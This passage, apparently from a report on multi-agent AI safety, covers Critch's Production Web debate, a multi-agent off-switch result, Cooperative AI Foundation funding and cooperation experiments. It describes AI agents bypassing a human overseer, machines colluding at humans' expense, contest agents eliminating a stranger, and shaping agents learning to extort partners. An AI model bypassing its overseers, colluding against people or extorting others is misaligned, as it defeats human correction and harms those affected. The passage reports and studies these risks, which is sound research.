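Christiano had asked for concrete risks, and at the end of March 2021 Critch supplied some in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process leads to much the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one member away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

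In Critch's main story, the "Production Web", companies buy software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. Automated companies increasingly trade with one another, replace their remaining staff, and stop using banks, which are too slow. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and customers have little to complain about because goods are cheap and plentiful. Even the boards cannot tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everybody agrees that the companies do not serve people, people depend on them and cannot shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

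Critch then changed the details, so that in one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate instead of losing their customers. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives every version. One response is to make each system care more about human survival. Another is to reduce the pressure and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch thought both were valuable and arguably necessary, but he believed researchers worried about extinction were giving the second too little technical attention.

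In the comments, Kosoy and Christiano objected that the companies in the story were misaligned in the usual sense. They asked why, if every automated chief executive wanted what its shareholders wanted, the shareholders ended up with nothing and no chief executive warned its board. Critch replied that the boards had told the systems to stop checking in because meetings made the company slow. Every board wanted all the companies to slow down, but the boards failed to agree on it. He treated alignment as a matter of degree, and each board accepted a little less of it to keep up. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

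This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means and partly about how quickly competition would erode concern for people. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 percent of income, while one owner reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is only about a third, which strengthens his point. Critch worried that owners who wanted to keep their influence would invest in or copy the most ruthless producers, whose values would then spread through the whole economy.

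Carl Shulman, another participant, added that a handful of governments could stop such a process. He argued that honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that leaders had so far avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident, estimating at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3 percent chance that a single power would take over the world.

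Kosoy's more general reason for putting single-agent alignment first was that people could ask their aligned systems to design better ways of cooperating. This might work for Ana and Ben, whose assistants have all week to arrange a deal. It is less reassuring if systems make binding commitments before anyone notices that they bargain badly. One commenter imagined military systems that honestly advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, and governments that trust them because they are so good at everything else. Shulman replied that he expected systems powerful enough to control nuclear weapons to be able to forecast that risk.

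The objectors' complaint was fair because the Production Web story does not identify a point at which a fully loyal system would contribute to the disaster. Ana and Ben's bookings show that loyal agents can leave everybody worse off, but the only loss in that example is a good dinner. The two sides disagreed about whether such losses could grow until they killed everyone, even if many powerful parties saw the danger coming, and neither had evidence that could settle the question.

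They ended up closer together on career advice. Critch wanted more of the newcomers to work on cooperation, but said he was not asking established alignment researchers to change subject. Shah still thought alignment was the better choice for technical research, all else being equal, but he thought a person's interest in the topic mattered much more. Critch agreed emphatically.

### Cooperation that shuts people out

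Someone can accept that interaction among AI systems is dangerous and still doubt that research on cooperation makes it safer. Critch raised this objection to the part of multi-agent learning he thought most promising. He worried, as in ARCHES, that machines would cooperate without people and eventually replace them. Kosoy made the related point that if single-agent alignment is flawed, it may be better for AI systems to coordinate badly, since misaligned systems are less dangerous when they cannot work together.

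One of Critch's 2021 stories illustrates the problem. Three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories, and they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. The agreement succeeds, but humanity still dies out.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's reply is to aim for "differential progress", favouring research that advances beneficial cooperation more than it advances collusion or coercion. This is easiest when the good and bad uses need different tools. A method for detecting secret messages between agents, for example, helps their overseers but is of little use to agents that want to collude. The ability to make commitments is harder to handle because it makes both promises and threats believable. Skill at punishing cheats is useful to fishing fleets trying to preserve a stock, but also to sellers trying to keep prices high. Funders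 therefore have to judge who is likely to use each result, as Critch did when he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10.

### Does safety carry over from one agent to two?

If groups of safe agents were always safe, there would be much less reason to study groups separately. Researchers later tested mathematically whether this holds for one basic property, corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

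They built on a model of a single agent that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The agent can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. It wants what the person wants but does not know exactly what that is. If the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to the person, acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. If it waits, the person will approve the action when it is worth 10 and switch the agent off otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 5 on average, so the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants gives it a reason to defer.

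People make mistakes, though, and a confident agent may prefer to act before a person can make one. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) calculate when the agent will wait for the person instead. If its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits as long as μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

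They then add a second agent under the same overseer, who in their example is a marketing manager. Each agent can launch an advertising campaign, wait for approval or scrap the campaign. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with σ and β again equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so the total profit is 40 percent of what the first would have earned alone plus 60 percent of what the second would have. If either campaign is scrapped, the remaining agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it prefers to wait, and each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. The table shows the profit each expects when neither campaign is scrapped.

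| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | Agent 1 −0.10, Agent 2 0.10 | Agent 1 0.41, Agent 2 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | Agent 1 −0.18, Agent 2 0.39 | Agent 1 0.39, Agent 2 0.40 |

If agent 2 waits, agent 1 expects slightly more from launching than from waiting, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Each launches because the manager may run only the other campaign if it waits. Both agents bypass the manager, although each would have expected a better result if both had waited. Neither is selfish, since both will receive whatever profit the firm makes, and they disagree only about which campaign is good.

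Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the value of the two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Whatever agent 2 does then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so agent 1's preference does not change. But a small departure from that sum can be enough to cause the failure. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, and doing both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. Alone, the agent waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. Once the other agent has decided to act, the first agent's action is worth 0.55, so it acts too. Agrawal and colleagues found similar failures with several other ways of combining the values, and conclude that they are the norm.

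They knew of only one earlier paper on the question, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) by Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, which showed that suitable beliefs can make agents defer in some special cases. The newer proof is more general but still depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that there is one overseer, and that the agents choose at the same moment without communicating, know each other's beliefs, and learn nothing from each other's behaviour. The overseer also has to be fallible, because waiting keeps every option open and would be at least as good as anything else if the overseer always chose the most profitable option. In both examples the agents start close to the limit of 0.5, so the proof shows that groups of corrigible agents can fail but not how often real ones would.

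Letting the agents talk would help in some cases. In an earlier workshop version, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the idea with two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber crisis. If both systems wait for human approval, each gets 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does better to wait if the other has more than a one in three chance of waiting, so a believable message that it will wait could be enough to get both to do so. A message would not be enough for the advertising agents, because agent 1 launches even when certain that agent 2 will wait.

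The proof supports Critch's view that making agents safe one at a time does not guarantee a safe group. It does not settle whether ordinary institutions could deal with the problem, as Christiano expected. A firm might, for example, make it impossible to launch a campaign without the manager's approval. Agrawal and colleagues suggest dividing work so that the combined value of different agents' actions is close to the sum of their separate values, or rewarding agents for waiting together, but they have not tested either remedy.

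## 2021 to 2024: the first funder and the new research groups

In May 2021, about five weeks after Critch published his Production Web story, Dafoe and his co-authors announced in a *Nature* comment the Cooperative AI Foundation and a $15 million commitment to it from the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The center, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations, became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures.

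Macroscopic started in 2019 and held about $200 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for effective altruists. Some of its money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. ABI's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on how the nonprofit got this money. Ruairi Donnelly, a Macroscopic co-founder, was FTX's chief of staff when the exchange launched its own digital token in 2019. He exchanged $562,000 of his salary for tokens at 5 cents each and had FTX send them to the nonprofit, which made millions by selling them after public trading opened at $1. Donnelly's lawyer said that the tokens were unpaid wages and did not belong to FTX, and that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct, according to Mintz's *Former FTX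 Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*.

### What the Foundation spent

The Cooperative AI Foundation spent its money slowly. The figures below come from its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the years ended 31 December 2023 and 31 December 2024.

| Period | Total spending | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2022 | £91,509 | £12,750 |
| 2023 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 |
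| 2024 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 |
| **Total** | **£4,168,653** | **£2,852,565** |

The total is a little over $5 million, about a third of the original commitment. It probably leaves out some early payments, because the figures begin more than a year after the announcement.

A shortage of money does not explain the pace. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received a little more than 350 applications for research grants, funded three for a total of £657,000, and asked for revisions to two more. In 2023 it had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it found enough good proposals. It ended 2024 with £2.7 million in reserve, about 18 times its own minimum.

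Either very few people could do the work, or many applicants misunderstood what the Foundation wanted. Misunderstanding was probably at least part of the problem, since the Foundation rewrote its guidelines to be more specific and began asking for a short proposal first. Either way, the area had surplus money but was badly neglected in the sense that too few researchers had good projects, so a larger donation would not have helped much in the short run.

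The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 research grants in December 2024.

| Project leaders and subject | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon: a new laboratory, FOCAL | 2021–25 | $500,000 |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford: multi-agent learning at a new laboratory, FLAIR | 2021–23 | £166,370 |
| Hadfield-Menell, MIT: a contest for cooperative agents | 2023–24 | $134,175 |
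| Khan, University College London: steering how other agents learn | 2023 | £10,000 |
| Halpern, Cornell: defining and signalling intentions | 2023–25 | $123,682 |
| Barfuss, Bonn: how groups of learning agents come to cooperate | 2023–25 | €172,000 |
| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard: commitments that lead others to cooperate | 2024 | $140,000 |
| Procaccia, Harvard: aligning AI with a group of people | 2024–25 | $233,264 |
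| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford: how people judge helping and hindering | 2024–25 | $500,000 |
| Jaques and Levine, Washington and Berkeley: cooperation and negotiation in language models | 2023–25 | $450,000 |
| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan: measuring how cooperative agents are | 2024–26 | $347,424 |
| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington: how norms emerge among agents | 2024–26 | $293,574 |

These come to $2,722,119, £176,370 and €172,000, or about $3.1 million altogether. The Foundation warns that the list may lack recent grants, and at least one seems to be missing. The two listed Harvard grants come to about £293,000, but the accounts for 2023 and 2024 record about £463,000 for Harvard. The list also leaves out the Foundation's support for students.

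The subjects of the grants changed as the technology did. The 2021 grants funded work on game theory and on agents that learn by trial and error. The last three grants in the table, worth about $1.1 million, funded work wholly or partly on language models.

Some of the money went to problems other than interaction among AI systems. Procaccia's project is what ARCHES calls multi/single, meaning that several people share one system. One of its methods multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that must choose a restaurant. Ana rates the first 9 and Ben rates it 1, while both rate the second 4. Adding the ratings favours the first restaurant by 10 to 8, but multiplying them favours the second by 16 to 9. Multiplying also removes a reason to exaggerate. If Ana multiplies all her ratings by ten, the second restaurant still wins by 160 to 90, so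 the assistant doesn't need to know whether a 9 from Ana means the same as a 9 from Ben.

### Two laboratories

The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, helped Vincent Conitzer set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. Macroscopic gave the lab another $3 million directly, according to the Foundation's *Announcements*. That gift was about as large as all 12 grants on the Foundation's list combined, so counting only the Foundation's grants would leave out about half of Macroscopic's funding for academic research in the field.

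FOCAL works on game theory for AI agents. In a talk, *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) said the laboratory was especially interested in "tragedies of algorithmic interaction" and in how the differences between AI systems and people might help avoid them. One such difference, described in ARCHES, is that programs, unlike people, can cooperate after reading each other's source code. FOCAL also runs workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

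The Foundation's money had a smaller role at Oxford, where Jakob Foerster was starting the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). The grant of £166,370 paid for the lab's first postdoctoral researcher, Christian Schroeder de Witt. The grant let the lab grow faster, but Foerster might well have started it without the money.

FLAIR studies agents that take into account how other agents learn, and may try to influence that learning. Ana and Ben's assistants show why this could help. Suppose they book tables every Saturday, and Ben's assistant learns from experience. If Ana's assistant always books all the tables it can, Ben's learns to do the same, and Ana and Ben get 1 each. Ana's assistant could instead book one table the first week and then copy what Ben's did the week before. If Ben's assistant then books everything, Ben gets 4 the first time but only 1 in each later week that it carries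 on. If it books one table every week, Ben gets 3 each time, so his assistant has reason to learn to book just one.

Researchers call it opponent shaping when an agent deliberately guides another agent's learning. An agent that can teach another to cooperate might also teach it to accept a bad deal. Khan's project at University College London tested opponent-shaping methods in more complicated games.

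### Students, contests and policy

The Foundation also tried to increase the number of people who could do this research. It held a summer school for about 50 early-career researchers in 2023 and another for 46 in 2024. It organised retreats for about 30 senior researchers in 2023 and 38 in 2024, and contests at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in both years. The second contest, for language-model agents that cooperate in text-based worlds, received 878 submissions from 197 participants.

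In autumn 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation started a fellowship for PhD students. It received 150 applications, judged 30 percent of them relevant and of high quality, and chose 16 fellows. Eight received full funding and the rest received other benefits. The fellowships cost £278,142 that year, more than any single university received.

Most evidence about these programmes comes from surveys of participants. In one, 74 percent of those at the 2024 summer school said it had made them more motivated to pursue a career in the field. These surveys cannot show how many would have entered the field anyway. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, acknowledges more broadly that many funded projects had not finished and that it was too early to draw conclusions about their long-term impact.

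The Foundation came closest to changing practice in 2024, when it joined the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models. By its own account, later drafts included most of the material it had proposed on multi-agent risks. This was a notable success for an organisation with an average of six employees, though a change to a draft does not yet require developers to test anything.

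### The Center on Long-Term Risk and other donors

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which had published Clifton's agenda, did most of its research itself. It spent £1.72 million between July 2021 and December 2022 and £2.01 million in 2023, according to its *Annual report and financial statements* (2023). That is close to what the Foundation spent in its first two and a half years of published accounts. But the money also paid for work on other topics, and staff costs made up less than half of the 2023 total. More than a third went on rent, maintenance and depreciation, mostly for an office the center had decided to leave.

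Most of the center's research was about conflict between AI systems. In 2022 its staff assessed remedies from Clifton's agenda, such as surrogate goals, and began to develop tests of how language models handle conflict. Its fund for outside researchers also supported a study of whether work on AI conflict is redundant with work on alignment, a question Critch and Christiano had disagreed about. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) reports that a significant majority of the year's research had not been shared with its intended audience, and that a series of posts on when technical work could reduce conflict "didn't get much engagement".

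The center was also short of money, unlike the Foundation. At the end of 2022 it cut its planned 2023 budget by 30 percent, and its staff took voluntary pay cuts. People and organisations with close ties to the center had supplied about 80 percent of its donations up to then, and they supplied just over half in 2023.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists two larger AI safety donors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among its supporters, but gives no amounts. Even with amounts, it would be hard to tell how much these donors spent on multi-agent safety, because gifts to the center also supported its other research. Estimating the area's share of all AI safety philanthropy would likewise require deciding how much of each general grant to count, as well as adding up giving across the whole field.

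The area looks well funded by one comparison. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created a fund for independent AI safety research of all kinds, starting with just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Macroscopic alone had already promised $15 million to the Foundation and $3 million to FOCAL.

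However, researchers who worked on single agents had many other sources of money and jobs, including the AI companies. The Foundation received nearly all its income in 2023 and 2024 from Macroscopic, which also supported FOCAL and the Center on Long-Term Risk. If Macroscopic had stopped funding them, all three would have had to look for new support at once.

### The same few people

Several of the people who argued that AI research neglected cooperation went on to run the Foundation. Dafoe, the first author of "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", chaired its board until 2025. There were four other founding trustees. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had written the *Nature* comment with him. The other two were Donnelly and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Macroscopic had invested in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds, according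 to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The Foundation's research director, Lewis Hammond, later led the 2025 report that called multi-agent risks understudied.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also lists as advisers Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, who co-wrote "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" with Dafoe. Three more advisers, Conitzer, Foerster and Natasha Jaques, led projects it had funded. Grants for their projects make up more than a third of the total value of the December 2024 list.

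This gives an outsider two reasons to worry. If donors believe that a problem is neglected, the people who said so benefit, so their word is weaker evidence than that of someone with nothing to gain. If the same experts advise the funder, receive its grants and review one another's proposals, they may also be reluctant to admit that a line of research has failed.

The usual reply is that a young field has few experts. That is persuasive when the field's leading researchers could fit into a retreat for 30 people, because a funder that avoided everyone with a connection would struggle to find competent reviewers. The timing also helps the Foundation's case. According to its 2023 accounts, some leading researchers would take on official advisory roles in 2024, so Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques apparently received their grants before becoming advisers. None of the project leaders on the list had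 co-written "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" or the *Nature* comment, and many were established in neighbouring subjects such as economics, psychology and the study of complex systems, so the Foundation was bringing new people in.

The Foundation had some formal safeguards. Outside experts reviewed applications, and trustees made the final decision on large grants. In 2024 it lowered the threshold for trustee decisions from £200,000 to £50,000. It reported no related-party transactions in 2023 or 2024, but this is limited reassurance because British accounting rules apply the term mainly to people who run or control a charity, their close relatives and businesses they control. A grant to an outside adviser's university would not normally count.

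Macroscopic's ties were closer than the Foundation's ties to its grantees. Donnelly co-founded Macroscopic, was a trustee of the Foundation, and chaired the Center on Long-Term Risk's board until July 2023. The center had advised Macroscopic on grants and also received money from it. Clifton, who became the center's executive director in 2023, is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic. He joined the Foundation's board in June 2025, on the day Donnelly left.

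This means that the Foundation and the Center on Long-Term Risk were not giving independent opinions when they both called the area neglected, though it doesn't show that any grant was a bad one. A donor from outside the circle spending its own money on the problem would be better evidence. The first large example came in 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announced that Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA had joined the Foundation and Google DeepMind in offering up to $10 million.

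## 2021 to 2024: what the experiments found

Agenda papers had made the case for the new field, and between 2021 and 2024 researchers ran experiments, some with the Foundation's money and some without. Most measured how well agents cooperate. One line of work produced a method that can make cooperation better or worse, and one team tested a simple remedy.

### Playing with strangers

Researchers often test game-playing agents with the same partners they trained with. Such agents may cooperate perfectly with each other but fail when they meet a newcomer. A maker of self-driving cars could not rely on agents like these, because its cars have to share the road with human drivers and rival companies' cars, in proportions it cannot know in advance. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to explain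 why they built Melting Pot, a set of 21 games for testing groups of trained agents. Nearly all of the team worked at DeepMind, which released the games for anyone to use.

In one of the games, Clean Up, players earn points by harvesting berries. The berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but players earn no points for cleaning it. Developers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like. The testers then add bots that the agents did not encounter in training, such as one that cleans only while others are cleaning, and the agents have to play with them without further training. In some tests the bots are a minority, and the agents have to keep cooperating without letting the bots exploit them. In others the agents are the minority and have to adopt the bots' conventions. A third kind of test fills the game with copies of one agent, which shows whether that agent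 relies on others to clean. The first version had about 85 tests.

Leibo and colleagues trained three types of agent to maximise their own points, and a second version of each that shared its points with the group. In a test of cooperation, the sharing agents did worse overall than the selfish ones. They had trained only with other cooperators, so strangers could easily take advantage of them. In Clean Up, however, only sharing agents learned to do much better than agents that moved at random. The team concluded that a good agent would have to balance selfishness and generosity according to the situation.

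The Foundation and DeepMind sponsored a contest in 2023 that used four of the games. It drew 672 submissions from 117 teams, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. The organisers ranked the 23 finalists by their agents' results in 51 unpublished tests, and eight teams beat the best earlier agents. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, count this as progress, but they also describe how some teams achieved it. The winning entry used hand-written rules for each game rather than learned behaviour, including a way to tell its own agents from strangers. In a game about dividing up territory, two agents from one entry killed the only stranger and then shared the land peacefully.

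This strategy worked because the contest, which was meant to promote cooperative intelligence, ranked entries only by the points their own agents scored. Leibo and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that researchers could also measure how the strangers fared. After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several measures of welfare would have discouraged such behaviour. The strategy was a small example of what Critch had worried about, machines that cooperate with one another at others' expense.

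Academics still use Melting Pot. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), for example, trains agents on six of its games. But these agents see the game as a grid of coloured pixels and learn its rules from scratch, so their scores are a poor guide to how the language models behind most of today's agents would behave.

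### How one agent teaches another

Researchers can use Melting Pot to detect failures of cooperation, but they need other tools to fix them. Opponent shaping, the method that Foerster's laboratory at Oxford works on, dates from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), by Foerster, Chen and colleagues. An ordinary learning agent adjusts to what others are doing now and ignores that they are learning too. The paper showed that two such agents usually learn to defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that takes into account how one agent's behaviour will affect what the other learns.

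For example, suppose Ana and Ben's assistants book tables every Saturday. As before, Ana and Ben get 3 each if both assistants book one table, and 1 each if both book as many as they can. If only one assistant books as many as it can, its user gets 4 and the other user gets 0. Ana's assistant books one table with probability p if Ben's booked one the week before, and with probability q if Ben's booked as many as it could.

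Ben gets 1 point fewer this week if his assistant books just one table, whatever Ana's assistant does. But booking just one makes Ana's assistant more likely, by p − q, to do the same next week, and Ben gets 3 points more whenever it does. Ben's assistant therefore has reason to learn to book just one table if 3(p − q) is greater than 1.

If Ana's assistant is an ordinary learner, it treats the behaviour of Ben's assistant as fixed. It gains a point each time it books everything, so it lowers both p and q towards 0. Ben's assistant then no longer gains anything by restraint, and Ana and Ben end up with 1 each. A shaping agent also accounts for how Ben's assistant will react to a change in p or q. It may keep p high, even though it scores lower in the short run, because that teaches Ben's assistant to book only one table.

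Let V(a, b) be Ana's expected result when her assistant behaves in way a and Ben's in way b. An ordinary learner changes a to raise V(a, b), while a LOLA agent changes a to raise V(a, b + Δb), where Δb is the next adjustment that Ben's assistant will make, which depends on a. Two LOLA agents that trained together learned to copy each other's last move, and so cooperated.

Ana's assistant could teach a more profitable lesson than copying, though. The table shows the average result each Saturday once Ben's assistant has learned its best response.

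| How Ana's assistant behaves | What Ben's assistant learns | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always books everything (p = 0, q = 0) | Book everything | 1 | 1 |
| Copies Ben's last move (p = 1, q = 0) | Book one table | 3 | 3 |
| Returns the favour 40 percent of the time (p = 0.4, q = 0) | Book one table | 3.6 | 1.2 |

In the last row, 3(p − q) is 1.2, just enough to keep Ben's assistant cooperating. Ana gets most of the benefit, but Ben would do even worse if his assistant stopped cooperating, a situation game theorists call extortion.

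Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built an agent that learned by itself to extort ordinary learners and to exploit LOLA agents. LOLA looks only a little way ahead and needs a model of how the other agent learns. The new agent avoids needing such a model by treating each whole game as one move in a longer game. It plays repeatedly, letting the other agent learn between games, and finds by trial and error which sequence of strategies earns the most in total. But two of the new agents learned to cooperate with each other, helped by a training schedule that began with ordinary learners as partners and gradually replaced them. All four researchers worked at Oxford, and the Foundation's grant had paid for the post of one of them, Schroeder de Witt.

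Earlier shaping algorithms did not fit the way language models are built, so it was unclear whether shaping would work on them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the method in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* and tested it on copies of a small Google model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A British research council partly funded the work. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each ended up earning 1 point per round. When one of them was a shaper, it earned 3.96 and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated a lot at first, then sharply cut back to a level that still kept its partner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

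The same method can also help both sides. In a stag hunt, where both players do best if they hunt together, a shaper raised each player's average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. A shaper could also teach its partner to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but only after the researchers had changed the shaper's rewards so that it valued mutual cooperation most. Opponent shaping therefore helps a shaper pursue the goal it already has, and is a remedy for conflict only if somebody also makes sure that the goal is a good one.

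Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test large models, and their players chose between two moves without talking. The exploitation also depended on the victim continuing to learn from the games it played. A company could remove that weakness by not training its assistant on encounters with strangers, though the assistant might still adapt within a long conversation.

### A lake that can run out

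Some of the best-known experiments on language models used a version of the overfishing problem that Manheim had described in 2018. In GovSim, the simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everybody took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit. If less than 5 tonnes is left, the stock collapses permanently.

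If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 tonnes double to 100, so fishing can continue indefinitely and each agent catches 120 tonnes in a year. If each catches 12 tonnes instead, the lake holds 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, too little for everyone to take 12. Each agent has caught 32 tonnes by the time the lake is empty. An agent concerned only with its own catch over the year therefore has reason to preserve the stock, although each month it would gain by taking more than its share.

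Piatti and colleagues added two versions with the same arithmetic, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners pollute a river. They ran each version five times per model. The table shows the models that sustained the resource for all 12 months in at least one run.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average gain per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 66.0 |
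| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 31.5 |

The weaker models usually used up the resource within a month or two, though probably not mainly out of greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models how much they would harvest without a group to talk to, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 percent of the time. Models that were better at working out how much the group could safely take also made the resource last longer. The four most successful models overused the resource by 22 percent more when they could not talk.

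To address this, the team added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most each agent could take without shrinking the resource if all of them took that much. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues link this to the moral test of asking, "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents a number that many of them could not work out, so the improvement may have come more from the arithmetic than from the moral idea.

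All five agents in these runs were copies of the same model with the same instructions, which makes cooperation easier than it would be among agents from different companies. In a harder test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth arrived with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 percent. In one of the more successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, but the others persuaded it to take less.

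Public funders in Germany, Switzerland and the United States supported GovSim, as did the Foundation, which later paid for follow-up work. GovSim tested several of the best models available at the time, which most experiments from these years did not, but its scores are now out of date. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed the gap between large and small models, and found that only the small ones needed the extra sentence to sustain the resource. This fits the idea that the original failures came mostly from poor foresight. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the lake to study how relationships among agents affect cooperation, but the most advanced model in its GovSim runs is GPT-4.1, which was well behind the best models by then.

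### The Concordia contest

The organisers of the Melting Pot contest turned to language models in 2024. The new contest used Concordia, DeepMind's software for simulations in which agents describe what they want to do in ordinary sentences and another language model, the game master, decides what happens. DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation were again the sponsors and provided $33,000 worth of computing. The main aim was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models, according to the Foundation's *Concordia Contest*. The event did well at this, given how many people entered.

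Agents faced five kinds of situation. Friends who wanted to spend the evening together had to agree on a pub, though some pubs closed unexpectedly. Merchants haggled over prices. Workers decided whether to give up wages to join a strike that would help everyone if enough of them joined. Two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. Contestants in a reality show talked before playing games like the prisoner's dilemma.

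Every entry in the final evaluation ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Entrants wrote only the code around it, which might give an agent a better memory or make it check a calculation. This kept costs down and prevented richer teams from winning with a stronger model. But the contest therefore compared ways of getting more out of one weak model, and could not measure how well the best models cooperated.

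In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which 25 teams submitted final agents. The agents met unfamiliar partners in 14 scenarios that the entrants had not seen, and the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. No people took part in the scenarios, so we don't know how human players would have scored.

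Only five entries were clearly better than the "rational agent", a simple agent that the organisers supplied, and most were about as good or worse. The Foundation had announced in March 2025 that 15 entries beat its highest baseline. Smith and colleagues counted only leads too large to put down to chance, which probably explains most of the difference.

Before the contest began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed most from the rational agent in their skill at persuasion. The worst entries were especially bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which the four GPT-4o agents had needed to do when the selfish newcomer joined them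 at the lake.

The evidence that language models cooperate badly with strangers is weak. Several entrants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, but the final scenarios changed the time, the place and the number of players as well as the partners, so any of these could have caused the drop. Entrants may also have tuned their code too closely to the practice scenarios. Gemma sometimes produced text unrelated to the task, and Smith and colleagues admit that this limited what they could learn about cooperation. They did not publish results for any other model.

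### Messages that an overseer cannot read

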